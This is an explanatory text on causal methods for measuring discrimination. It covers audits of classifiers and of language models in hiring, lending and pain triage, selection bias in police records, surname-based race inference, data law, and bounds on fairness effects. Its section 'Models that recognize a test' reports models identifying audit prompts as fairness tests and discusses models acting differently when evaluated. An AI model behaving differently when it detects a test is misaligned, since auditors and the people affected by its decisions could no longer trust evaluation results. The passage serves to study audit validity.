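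Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, under the standard fairness model, an optimal score has the same direct, indirect and spurious effects as the outcome it predicts. The theorem does not cover the decision made by applying a threshold to that score. In the small Berkeley model, admitting everyone with a predicted chance of at least one half has the following results:

| | Gap in the recorded admissions | Gap after applying the threshold |
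|---|---|---|
| Committees ignore sex; more men choose science | 14 points | 20 points |
| Committees favor men; equal shares choose science | 14 points | 0 |

In both versions the threshold admits everyone who applied to science and nobody else. This increases the effect of sex through choice of department and eliminates the direct effect. (Plečko and Bareinboim analyze the same equations and conclude that the threshold always increases the direct effect, but their formula fits a mediator that varies continuously, not one with two values.)

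### Checks on the deployed model

An auditor who can query the finished system can do without most of these assumptions. The auditor should query the final decision as well as the score, and should repeat the queries after each update because results for one version do not carry over to the next.

One check can establish fairness without a causal graph, faithfulness or any assumption about the training data. An auditor holds the admissible inputs fixed, varies all the others, including S, and sees whether the approval rate ever changes. If it does not, the classifier in effect uses only admissible attributes, so every directed path from S to the decision passes through one of them. The decision is then justifiably fair by the theorem of Salimi and colleagues.

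A failed check is less informative, because it does not prove that the classifier is unfair. The postcode classifier fails if postcode is inadmissible, but it is unfair only if S affects where people live. The check also takes more work as the number of inputs grows. Twenty inadmissible yes-or-no inputs have about a million combinations for each setting of the admissible ones, and an auditor who tries only a sample may miss the combination that changes the classifier's output.

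An auditor can also compare predictions with later outcomes in each group to check whether the classifier is "reasonable" for both. If outputs vary from run to run, the auditor can submit each file several times unchanged to measure how much of a difference is noise.

### Audits of language models in 2026

A language model that reads résumés has no separate input for S and no finite list of inputs to try. Auditors therefore change something in the text that indicates S, usually a name, as researchers did in correspondence studies of employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, June 2026) reported a test of hiring decisions. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) added lending and medical triage, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, November 2026) examined the treatment of pain.

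| | Gao and colleagues | Vohra and Ravikiran | Young and Matthews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 14 | 5 | 17, in 24 configurations |
| Size | 24,024 pairs of applicants per model | 40,726 requests | 58,080 responses |
| Sign of race | Name | Name | Name or explicit label |
| Output | Yes or no to a phone interview | Rating, yes or no, or ranking | Pain rating and opioid decision |
| Main result on race | One model favored White names, nine favored Black names and four showed no clear gap | None of 36 planned comparisons (race and sex) survived correction | None of 1,386 comparisons (race and sex) survived correction |

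Gao and colleagues drew about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of profiles for each. The profiles in a pair differed only in having a distinctively Black or White name. With the oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, the rate of yes answers was 2.12 percentage points higher for White names (95 percent confidence interval 1.82 to 2.43), about the same gap that Kline and colleagues found among large employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White names. Nine favored Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and seven of those results remained significant after a correction for testing 14 models. Similarly, GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex differences favored women, by up to 5.80 points.

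Gao and colleagues suggest that newer post-training methods reversed the bias. This is plausible, but the comparison between generations relies on a single model from 2023, and the models also differ in many other ways.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested an earlier finding about charitable aid. In that study, models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. The new audit used 12 profiles in each of three fields, presented each profile under 40 names, and asked five models to rate the profiles from 1 to 5, accept or reject them, or rank four at once. The 36 planned comparisons were between each of three racial groups and White applicants, and between women and men, in each field and format.

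The reversal did not appear. Applications with Black names received slightly higher hiring ratings, by 0.047 points (interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half the advantage in the aid study, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for 36 comparisons. Rankings showed no clear penalty. For hiring, an enlarged sample ruled out a penalty as large as the one in the aid study, but the data for lending and triage were too imprecise to rule one out.

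The order of the list mattered about as much as anything in the applicants' names. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference, although the data cannot establish that the first effect is really the larger. (Young and Matthews describe this finding as an effect of rating versus ranking, but it concerns position in the list.)

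Young and Matthews gave models six emergency cases of their own and 50 that a clinician had written for an existing dataset. They described each patient as a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman and compared the models' answers with those for a White man in the same case. On the 50 cases, they could rule out a difference of more than a quarter of a point on the ten-point pain scale in 237 of 238 comparisons. The results for opioids were less precise. In nine of 238 comparisons, Young and Matthews could not rule out a gap of 10 percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid.

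When Young and Matthews corrected only for the seven comparisons within each configuration and outcome, six differences remained significant. All six involved explicit labels and favored Black patients. For example, one version of the DeepSeek model offered opioids to Black men about 10 points more often than to White men. None of the six remained significant after correction for 1,386 comparisons, which requires far stronger evidence for each. A difference in a particular model could still be real, and a hospital that used that version of DeepSeek would have reason to test it again.

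### How far the three audits agree

The audits' findings are more alike than their headlines. None found that a recent model significantly disadvantaged Black people, and the small differences that did appear mostly favored them. In the pain audit, Black patients with explicit race labels received a higher average pain rating than White patients in 15 of 17 configurations, but the median difference was only 0.03 points.

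Findings on hiring disagree somewhat. Gao and colleagues found gaps of up to 3 points in yes-or-no decisions, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran found an average gap between Black and White names of 0.2 points across five models, with an interval that excluded anything much above half a point. Only one of those five models, a version of Qwen, was also in the June audit. The choice of applications may explain part of the difference. A name with a small effect can change a yes-or-no answer only when the application is close to the model's threshold, and thousands of job advertisements probably produce more borderline cases than 12 résumés do.

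The September audit could also have missed small effects. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. When they added a disparity of 0.50 standard deviations, they recovered 0.48, but they could not distinguish a disparity of 0.10 from zero.

Averages also hide most of what happens to individual applicants. In the June audit, Llama 3.1 8B, the model that most favored Black names, gave the two applicants different answers in 15 percent of pairs (3,643). The published gap implies that about 2,180 of these differences favored the Black name and about 1,460 favored the White name. Some of them could be random, and the audit did not measure how often the model changed its answer when given the same prompt again.

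Young and Matthews found that a new identity changed a model's answer only slightly more often than asking the same question again did, with a median excess of half a percentage point. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in nearly a million résumé summaries by four models. Changing the name sometimes altered the tone of the sentence evaluating the applicant, but in 72 to 88 percent of the cases where the tone changed a lot, rerunning the same name also changed it a lot. When two of the models scored applicants from that sentence alone, the scores under eight names differed by at least two points out of ten in 14 to 21 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent when they scored the résumé itself. No group did consistently better or worse.

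The part of this instability that is noise does not necessarily violate counterfactual fairness, though Nghiem and colleagues regard all of it as a violation. The definition compares probabilities, so a score that varies just as much between two runs with the same name can satisfy it. Applicants are still treated poorly, because their chances depend partly on luck.

Responses varied much more between models than between patients. In the pain audit, the share of responses recommending the high opioid dose for the White male patient ranged from 6 to 93 percent across configurations. Switching on a model's step-by-step reasoning also changed its overall level of prescribing more than it changed any gap between groups. An audit of one configuration is therefore weak evidence about another.

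### What changing a name measures

Replacing "Emily Walsh" with "Lakisha Washington" in a prompt is an intervention on text. If every application appears equally often under each name, the difference in the model's outputs between the names is an effect of the name. This effect corresponds to the first factor in the formula. As in the experiments with employers, it leaves out any effect of race on the rest of the résumé.

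Even this limited claim depends on assigning names to applications carefully. In one part of the September audit, applications with White names received an average rating of 3.43 under a reworded prompt, and those with Black names 3.01. Vohra and Ravikiran then found that their procedure had put Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original prompt, against 3.39 for the others. The gap disappeared when they compared names on the same applications, so application quality had been a confounder within the experiment.

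The choice of names can also distort an audit's results. In the pain audit, one model rated patients of other identities 0.13 points higher than a White man called Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher than a White man called Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the audit, an effect specific to his name would have looked like an effect of race and sex.

A name also carries several meanings. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) studied Chilean surnames associated with the elite and, because these are often unusual, included other rare surnames to separate status from rarity. When asked to guess people's schooling from surnames alone, all eight models gave elite surnames a higher probability of high status than the other rare ones. But in decisions on admissions, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, elite surnames had almost no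 advantage over common ones when qualifications were the same. For five models, the results ruled out an effect larger than 0.10 standard deviations. So a null result need not mean that a model did not detect the social meaning of a name, and a model's ability to state a stereotype is not evidence that the stereotype affects its decisions.

One of the eight models scored files lower when they contained any surname than when they contained none. As with prosecutors, removing a sign of identity has a different effect from switching it.

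An audit's result can depend on which sign of group membership the auditor chooses. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) presented moral dilemmas to language models and subtracted the share of answers that shifted against a person from the share that shifted in the person's favor. For most models, this difference was lower when a name indicated the person's group than when the prompt stated it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels in questions about health care, salaries and law. Across 14.8 million prompts, Young and Matthews reported that signs of the same group changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways, so conclusions about bias could differ even in direction. A model that ignores names may therefore still respond to the way someone writes.

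### Unrealistic inputs

A classifier returns an output for any input, including inputs that match no real person. Suppose again that postcode always matches S, and that one classifier uses only postcode while another uses only S. They make identical decisions about every real applicant, but switching S in an applicant's file changes only the second classifier's decision. The audit correctly detects a difference between the classifiers. That difference doesn't affect today's applicants, but it would if people began to move between postcodes.

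In a more typical dataset, only a few minority applicants might live in the rich suburb, so the classifier would have few examples to learn from and its output for them may be erratic. An audit that gives every combination equal weight can then find a large gap that affects almost nobody. Averaging over actual files instead can miss a severe gap that affects a few applicants.

The same problem is harder to see in text. One of the six emergency cases in the pain audit was a sickle cell crisis. The disease is much more common among people of African descent, so changing the patient's race also changes how typical the case is. Young and Matthews repeated their analysis of the first four models without the sickle cell case and reached the same conclusions.

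A prompt can also make a finding of equal treatment nearly automatic by preventing bias from appearing. In the pilot study, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied that number every time. Nine of the 17 later configurations offered the White male patient an opioid in at least 95 percent of responses, so no other patient could receive one much more often.

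### Models that recognize a test

Four identical résumés under four names look like a test of discrimination. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models in a separate session what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. The models also ranked all four candidates equally every time, and did the same when the résumés differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. This format therefore cannot measure a preference, and the ties are not evidence of special care about race. The ranking estimates came instead from sets of applications that varied in quality, with names and quality balanced over many requests. Models described only 2 percent of these as fairness tests.

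How often models identify a test depends heavily on how the auditor asks. When the question listed a fairness test among the possible answers, models chose it for 70 percent of the disguised sets, but also for 74 percent of similar sets that contained no contrast between groups. These answers may reflect the list of options more than anything the models detected while ranking the applicants.

If a model responds differently to tests, the assumption of a stable mechanism fails. The audit measures P(ŷ | x, s, T = 1), where T = 1 means the request looks like a test, but applicants face P(ŷ | x, s, T = 0), where T = 0 means ordinary use. More test requests of the same kind only make the estimate of the first probability more precise. The charitable-aid study reported disparities several times larger when it disguised the comparison. Vohra and Ravikiran could not check whether disguise had this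 effect in their own data, because every candidate tied in one format, leaving no gap to compare with the gap in the disguised format.

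## When people or the sensitive attribute are missing from the data

Someone studying people's past decisions has only the recorded cases and can't create new ones to test, as an auditor of a classifier can. If an earlier decision that depended on S determined who entered the records, the groups in them were selected differently. This selection bias can hide discrimination or even reverse its apparent direction.

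Suppose police officers have 200 encounters with Black civilians and 200 with white civilians. Half of the encounters in each group are serious (such as assault) and half are minor (such as jaywalking). Officers stop the civilian and file a record in every serious encounter, but in minor ones they do so only if the civilian is Black.

| | Black civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Serious encounters | 100, all recorded | 100, all recorded |
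| Minor encounters | 100, all recorded | 100, none recorded |
| Uses of force, all in serious encounters | 30 | 20 |
| Force per recorded encounter | 30 of 200 (15%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Force per encounter | 30 of 200 (15%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |

In the records, police use force on white civilians at a rate 5 percentage points higher than on Black civilians, but over all encounters the rate is 5 points higher for Black civilians. The 100 minor stops of Black civilians cause the reversal. These stops are discriminatory, but they end without force, so they lower the recorded rate for Black civilians.

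Being stopped is a collider here. Race and seriousness are unrelated across all encounters, but among recorded ones, every encounter with a white person is serious and only half of those with Black people are. If the records include seriousness, an analyst could compare only the serious cases and find 30 percent against 20. The problem is harder when the difference lies in something unrecorded, such as how suspicious the officer felt.

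### The dispute over police records

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, made this argument against a large body of research on police behavior, including the economist Roland Fryer's 2019 study of stops in New York. Their unit of analysis is the encounter, and they imagine replacing the civilian with one of another race in the same scene. They sort encounters by what the officer would do: stop anyone, stop only a minority civilian, stop only a white civilian, or stop nobody. If officers never stop people for being white, every recorded stop of a white civilian is one in which the officer would have stopped anyone, while the recorded stops of minority civilians also include people whom officers would have let pass had they been white. Even assigning civilians to encounters at random would not make the two sets of records comparable, because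 officers would still choose whom to stop afterwards, and the records include only those stops.

The correction they derive is simple for minority civilians whom police stopped. Let ρ be the share of those stops that would not have happened to a white civilian. Without a stop there is no force, so if the same people had been white, the rate of force would have been only 1 − ρ times the rate in white stops. The effect of race among minority stops is therefore

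P(Y = 1 | minority, stopped) − (1 − ρ) P(Y = 1 | white, stopped),

provided that minority and white encounters were alike to begin with. In the example ρ is one half, and the formula gives 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.05. The uncorrected comparison gives −0.05.

Records of stops are compatible with almost any value of ρ, so Knox and colleagues took their values from two earlier studies of New York. One compared stops with previous arrests and implied that 32 percent of stops of Black civilians were discriminatory. The other compared how often stops found evidence of the suspected crime, which was 3.8 percent of the time for white civilians and 2.5 percent for Black civilians. If stops that officers would make regardless of race find evidence 3.8 percent of the time in both groups, then at least 34 percent of stops of Black civilians must be discriminatory. Even if discriminatory stops never found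 evidence, they would have to make up that share to lower the overall rate to 2.5 percent.

The New York data contain about 5 million stops between 2003 and 2013. Without the correction, Knox and colleagues estimate that officers laid hands on Black and Hispanic civilians about 75,000 times when they would not have done so to a white civilian. With it, the estimate is 307,000, or 39 percent of all uses of force against those groups instead of 10 percent. The larger figure counts all force in a discriminatory stop, including cases where the officer, once the stop had begun, would have treated a white person the same way. (A *Corrigendum* (2026) reports that a coding error set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 for Black civilians in one of the article's tables. Correcting it changes the figures slightly and leaves the conclusions as they were.)

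Knox and colleagues conclude that uncorrected comparisons always understate discrimination against minorities. This conclusion assumes that force is at least as likely in encounters where officers would stop anyone as in those where they would stop only a minority civilian. *Bias both ways*, a note on the dispute, accepts their proofs but gives an example where this assumption fails. In the example, each of two types of officer sees 1,000 Black and 1,000 white civilians.

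| | Diligent officers | Lazy, violent officers |
|---|---|---|
| Black civilians stopped | 600 | 200 |
| White civilians stopped | 500 | 100 |
| Stops of Black civilians that end in force | 20% | 90% |
| Stops of white civilians that end in force | 10% | 10% |

The records show force in 300 of 800 Black stops and 60 of 600 white stops, a gap of 27.5 points. But changing the civilian's race in each recorded stop, with the stop itself left in place, would change the rate of force by 25 points on average. The records overstate the effect because race doubles the number of stops by violent officers but raises the number by diligent officers by only a fifth, so violent officers account for a larger share of the Black stops. The severity assumption is natural when the civilian's conduct determines whether force is used, but much less safe when the officer's temperament does. Data that identify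 the officer would help to tell which is the case.

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2021), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, avoid both ρ and the severity assumption by estimating a ratio of risks instead of a difference. With Bayes' rule, the ratio for all encounters is

(ratio of force rates in the records) × (odds that a recorded stop involves a minority civilian) / (odds that an encounter does).

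In the example, the recorded ratio is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. The odds are 2 to 1 among recorded stops and 1 to 1 among encounters, so the corrected ratio is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, the same as 15 percent over 10 percent. The formula requires the racial mix of encounters but not their number.

In the New York records, police used force 29 percent more often in stops of Black civilians than in stops of white ones, a ratio of 1.29. Zhao and colleagues obtained a corrected ratio of 13.6 when they took the racial mix from a census survey of the metropolitan area, and 32.3 when they took it from a national survey about contact with the police. They therefore state that a naive approach may understate the effect by a factor of ten or more.

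The direction of that correction is more believable than its size, because neither survey counts the people officers see. If police spend more time in Black neighborhoods, Black people make up a larger share of encounters than of residents. If 80 percent of stops involve Black civilians, the correction factor is 12 when they are 25 percent of encounters, but only 4 when they are half. The main estimates also don't adjust for where an encounter took place or what the civilian was doing. A breakdown by precinct used residents as a stand-in for encounters, which was a problem in the Central Park precinct, where the census counted 25 residents.

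Better figures require data on people whom police saw but did not stop. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) makes the same point about traffic stops, where an analyst needs the number of encounters with minority drivers as well as the number of stops. Knox and colleagues had suggested using highway cameras. In *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025), Aggarwal and colleagues used more than 19 million location readings from the phones of 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida, collected whether or not police were interested in the car. Minority drivers were 24 to 33 percent more likely to receive a speeding citation than white drivers traveling at the same speed. This estimate covers the decisions to stop and to cite together, so it does not require limiting the analysis to drivers who were stopped. The method works well for speeding because phones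 can measure speed, but it would not work for stops based on conduct that phones cannot record, such as a pedestrian looking furtive.

### The effect among people already arrested

Gaebler and colleagues reply that some studies can still estimate a narrower effect despite selection. Their imagined experiment with altered police reports would measure this effect, which is the average of Y(b) − Y(w), the difference between charging decisions on files marked Black and white, among people already arrested. (Race-masking trials test a related change.) The prosecutor's perception of race cannot have affected the arrest, which happened before the prosecutor opened the file, even if the officer's perception did.

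To estimate it from records, they need a condition they call subset ignorability. Let S be race as the prosecutor perceives it, X everything else the analyst knows about the case, and M = 1 for people whom police arrested. The condition is that

Y(b) and Y(w) are each independent of S, given X and M = 1.

In other words, take arrested people whose cases look the same in the analyst's data. If prosecutors perceived all of them as Black, they would charge those who really were Black and those who really were white at the same rate, and likewise if they perceived all of them as white. With overlap as well, the effect equals

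Σ_x [P(Y = 1 | S = b, x, M = 1) − P(Y = 1 | S = w, x, M = 1)] P(x | M = 1).

This is the ordinary comparison of like cases, restricted to the people in the records. The condition holds if X includes everything that influences the prosecutor. Arrest is still a collider, so among arrested people race may be related to conduct that nobody recorded. But the prosecutor did not see that conduct and knows only what the officer reported, so comparing cases with the same report blocks the path. This holds even if the officer arrested people because of their race or falsified the report. In simulations by Gaebler and colleagues, estimates that used the report were right on average, no matter how discriminatory the arrests were. Estimates that left it out understated the prosecutors' bias, because the simulated Black arrestees were less likely to have been dealing drugs.

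Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, object that this does not solve the problem for research on force during stops. The same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and the same unrecorded suspicion can influence both decisions. Subset ignorability then holds only if separate biases happen to cancel exactly, as though "race is forgotten and then re-randomized" after the stop. They say no such coincidence is necessary if race does not affect who enters the data, or if no unrecorded factor influences both decisions. The second condition nearly holds when a prosecutor works only from a file that the analyst also has.

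So the two groups disagree less about prosecutors than about police officers, and their positions have moved closer. In the draft that Knox and colleagues criticized, Gaebler and colleagues treated cases with one decision-maker and cases with two as much the same. In a later version, they concede that discrimination is hard to isolate when one person makes both decisions, and they give the use of force as the main example.

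They applied the method to felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019.

| | Black and white arrestees | Male and female arrestees |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 25,918 | 34,871 |
| Share charged | 51% and 50% | 51% and 45% |
| Difference after adjustment, in points | −0.8 | 2.5 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | −1.8 to 0.2 | 1.4 to 3.7 |

The adjustment covers criminal history, alleged offenses, place, time, weapons and other facts of the case, but not everything the prosecutors saw. Forensic evidence, for example, was missing from the data, so subset ignorability can hold only approximately. Gaebler and colleagues calculate that an omitted factor as informative as the alleged offenses could change the sign of the result for race, and that one as informative as all the other facts together could raise the estimate above 13 points. They consider this extreme and conclude that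 race and sex had limited effects on charging in that county. For race, that conclusion seems fair as long as nothing so important is missing.

The condition is most plausible when different people make the earlier and later decisions, the later decision-maker works from documents, and the analyst has all of those documents. Many loan and admissions decisions are like this. The condition is least plausible when the decision-maker meets the person, as in a job interview or a street stop, because records seldom capture tone and manner.

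Even a perfect estimate of the effect at charging leaves out whatever happened before the case reached the prosecutor. If police arrest only Black jaywalkers and prosecutors charge every arrested jaywalker, the effect at charging is zero, although no white jaywalker is charged. Something similar may have happened in the county's drug possession cases. Prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at nearly the same rate, but 464 of the 748 people they charged were Black, a far larger share than in the county's population. The estimate also adjusts for criminal records without accounting for earlier discrimination that may have lengthened some of them.

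### Inferring race from surname and address

The county's files also listed both Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people as "white", so Gaebler and colleagues used surnames to guess who was Hispanic. Many lenders, insurers and websites have no record of race, so anyone who wants to compare groups has to infer S for everyone.

The usual method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two sets of census figures: the racial makeup of people with a given surname, and where each racial group lives. For surname n and neighborhood g,

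P(s | n, g) = P(s | n) P(g | s) / Σ_{s′} P(s′ | n) P(g | s′).

Suppose that in a population of Black and white people, 40 percent of those with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are white. Suppose also that 3 in every 1,000 Black people and 1 in every 1,000 white people live in a certain neighborhood. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.4 × 0.003 = 0.0012 for Black people and 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for white people, so a person with that surname in that neighborhood is Black with probability two thirds. The formula assumes that surname and neighborhood are unrelated within each racial group. The assumption fails if, for example, Black people with surnames that are common among white people tend to live in more mixed neighborhoods.

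The result estimates how people would describe themselves on a census form. Someone deciding on an application may also see only the name and address. In that case, the inferred race could be closer to what the decision-maker perceived than the applicant's own answer.

When errors in S have nothing to do with the decision, they shrink the measured gap, as with the lender whose files gave the wrong S for a random 10 percent of each group. Errors in inferred race are rarely so harmless, because surname and address are related to income and much else. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for loans. In North district 800 of the applicants are Black and 200 white, and in South district it is the other way round. The lender approves 44 percent of applicants in North and 56 percent in South. An analyst who has only addresses labels everyone in North as Black and everyone in South as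 white, and reports a gap of 12 points. Two very different lenders would produce those figures:

| Approval rate | Lender 1 considers only race | Lender 2 considers only district |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants, North | 40% | 44% |
| White applicants, North | 60% | 44% |
| Black applicants, South | 40% | 56% |
| White applicants, South | 60% | 56% |
| True gap between the races | 20 points | 7.2 points |
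| Gap the analyst reports | 12 points | 12 points |

For Lender 1, the labels understate the disparity because a fifth of each labeled group belongs to the other race. For Lender 2, they overstate it because the analyst mislabels the Black applicants in South, who have a better chance of approval. Leaving them out of the Black group makes the Black approval rate look lower than it is.

Using probabilities instead of labels does not solve this. If the analyst counts each applicant in North as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one, and the reverse in South, the estimated gap is 7.2 points for both lenders, which is correct for Lender 2 but much too small for Lender 1.

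Inferring a missing sensitive attribute causes more problems for causal questions than for simple comparisons. To find a direct effect of race, the analyst would have to compare Black and white applicants from the same district, but labels based only on district assign everyone there the same race. Adding surnames creates some variation within districts, but the estimate then depends entirely on how well surnames indicate race there.

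### What bounds and linked records can recover

The analyst can work out which gaps are possible without knowing anyone's race. North has 440 approvals and 200 white applicants, so between 240 and 440 of the approvals went to Black applicants. In South, between zero and 200 approvals did. The lender therefore approved between 24 and 64 percent of Black applicants, and the approval rate for white applicants falls from 76 to 36 percent as the rate for Black applicants rises. The true gap could range from 52 points in favor of white applicants to 28 points in favor of Black applicants.

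Two assumptions narrow this a great deal. Suppose that within each district the lender approves white applicants at least as often as Black ones, and that within each race it approves applicants from South at least as often as those from North. The gap must then lie between 7.2 and 20 points, with Lender 2 at one end and Lender 1 at the other. However, the first assumption takes the direction of any discrimination for granted, so an analyst can use it to judge how large a disparity is but not to test whether the lender disfavors Black applicants. (The next section covers bounds for causal effects in general.)

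Linking the files to a source that contains race gives more information. Some US states ask for race on voter registration forms, and a survey can ask applicants directly. If the analyst learned the race of a random half of the applicants, North alone would supply about 400 Black and 100 white applicants. The expected gap in their approval rates would be 20 percentage points under Lender 1 and zero under Lender 2, with a standard error of about 5 points, small enough to tell the lenders apart. A random twentieth would include only about 10 white applicants from North, too few to distinguish the lenders reliably.

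The linked half is seldom a random sample, though. People who have moved recently or are not citizens are less likely to appear on a voter roll, and they may also be less likely to get a loan. Linking can therefore supply S for some people but leave others out of the analysis, which brings back selection bias.

### The law on collecting sensitive data

Organizations often lack data on S because the law discourages them from asking for it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation bans the processing of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the rule also covers data that reveal such traits indirectly, so organizations cannot avoid it by inferring a trait instead of asking.

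In 2026 the EU widened an exception for detecting bias. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the details of the amending law: Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated July 8 and published on July 24. It entered into force on July 27, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The regulation adds an Article 4a to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Under this article, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, providers of high-risk AI systems may process special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Among the conditions are that:

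- other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not achieve the purpose;
- technical limits prevent reuse, and security is state of the art;
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias.

Article 4a extends the possibility to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended keeping the strict necessity test and a narrow scope, according to the National Law Review. The article makes it lawful to hold the data but does not oblige anyone to reveal their ethnicity, so some data will still be missing. Because the data must be deleted, a later audit may require collecting it again. The article concerns AI systems, so a study of decisions by police officers or admissions committees needs another legal basis, such as the exception for research and statistics.

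The United States has no general rule of this kind, and its rules differ by sector. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids creditors to ask about an applicant's race or sex, though it allows them to ask when testing their own compliance. For home mortgages, however, federal rules require lenders to ask for this information and report it. Researchers can therefore use recorded race when they study mortgages, but they usually have to infer it for car loans and credit cards. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau postponed a rule requiring lenders to collect similar data on the owners of small businesses.

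Employers are generally allowed to collect such data. In 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission still required private employers with at least 100 employees to report how many people of each race and sex they employed in each type of job. These counts leave out the applicants whom the employers turned away, just as records of police stops leave out the people whom police did not stop.

Executive Order 14281, of April 2025, directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, which covers neutral practices that harm one group more than another. This weakens one of the main reasons companies had for measuring such disparities. The order does not prohibit collecting data on race or sex, and it leaves the ban on intentional discrimination in place.

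## Bounds and sensitivity analysis when assumptions are uncertain

Records that include S for everyone do not determine its effect, but they rule out some values. In the earlier lending example, half the applicants have S = 1, and the lender approved 30 percent of them and 50 percent of the others. Those records fit one model in which the effect is −0.20 and another in which it is zero. An analyst who cannot choose between the two models can still calculate the lowest and highest effects possible in any model that fits the records.

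### Bounds that need no causal graph

Suppose everyone had S = 1. The half who already have S = 1 would get the same decisions as before. Let q be the share of the other half whom the lender would approve. Then

P(Y = 1 | do(S = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5q = 0.15 + 0.5q.

Nobody has observed q, so it could be anything from 0 to 1, and the probability lies in [0.15, 0.65]. Similarly, let r be the share of the S = 1 applicants whom the lender would approve if they had S = 0. Then

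P(Y = 1 | do(S = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5r = 0.25 + 0.5r,

which lies in [0.25, 0.75]. Subtracting gives an effect of −0.10 + 0.5(q − r). It is lowest when q = 0 and r = 1 and highest when q = 1 and r = 0, so the bounds on the effect are [−0.60, 0.40]. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990.

Without any data, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the records halve the range. Its width is always exactly 1, because each unknown rate concerns one group and the two groups make up the whole population. The range also always includes zero, because the records are always consistent with every applicant receiving the same decision with a different S. Recording more about the applicants does not narrow the range by itself. Calculating the bounds separately for each district and averaging them gives [−0.60, 0.40] again.

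Narrower bounds require assumptions about q and r:

| Assumption | Range of the effect |
|---|---|
| None | −0.60 to 0.40 |
| Nobody would do better with S = 1 than with S = 0 | −0.60 to 0 |
| If everyone had the same S, the lender would approve the actual S = 0 applicants at least as often as the others | −0.20 to 0.40 |
| Both of these | −0.20 to 0 |
| q is within 0.1 of 0.3, and r is within 0.1 of 0.5 | −0.30 to −0.10 |

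The assumption that nobody would do better with S = 1 cannot help to test for discrimination, and neither can the similar assumption in the previous section. The assumption about equal treatment is plausible if the S = 0 applicants are richer on average. It fails if minority applicants expect to be turned down and apply only when they are unusually well qualified. Under both assumptions, the effect can be no larger than the observed gap.

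Only the range in the last row excludes zero. The assumption in that row is that the two groups' outcomes would differ by at most 10 points if they had the same S. If the analyst allows 20 points instead, the range becomes −0.40 to 0.

### Sampling models that fit the data

With mediators, confounders and several hidden causes, working out bounds by hand becomes difficult. In October 2025, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim proposed a general method in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*. It works for any data in which each variable has a limited number of values:

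1. Run a causal discovery algorithm called Fast Causal Inference (FCI), which uses independences in the data to find the causal graphs that fit them and allows for hidden common causes.
2. Discard the graphs that contradict what people know about the subject.
3. For each remaining graph, draw thousands of structural causal models that fit the records.
4. Calculate the effect in each model, sort the results and report the middle 95 percent.

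The paper proves that step 3 needs to consider only a limited number of values for each hidden cause, even though a hidden cause could have infinitely many, which would otherwise make the step impossible. If four yes-or-no variables share hidden causes, each hidden cause needs only 2⁴ + 1 = 17 values to reproduce any records together with any possible value of the effect. In a test on 50,000 simulated records, the intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

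Rho and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS scores, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high. The table divides each observed gap into its three parts, in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals:

| | African American minus others | Men minus women | Over 30 minus under 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed gap in high scores | 25.4 | 6.3 | −20.2 |
| Direct part | 0 | 0 | −45.1 to −3.3 |
| Indirect part | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −11.1 to −3.5 |
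| Spurious part | 23.5 to 27.7 | −12.8 to 15.2 | −26.1 to 31.6 |

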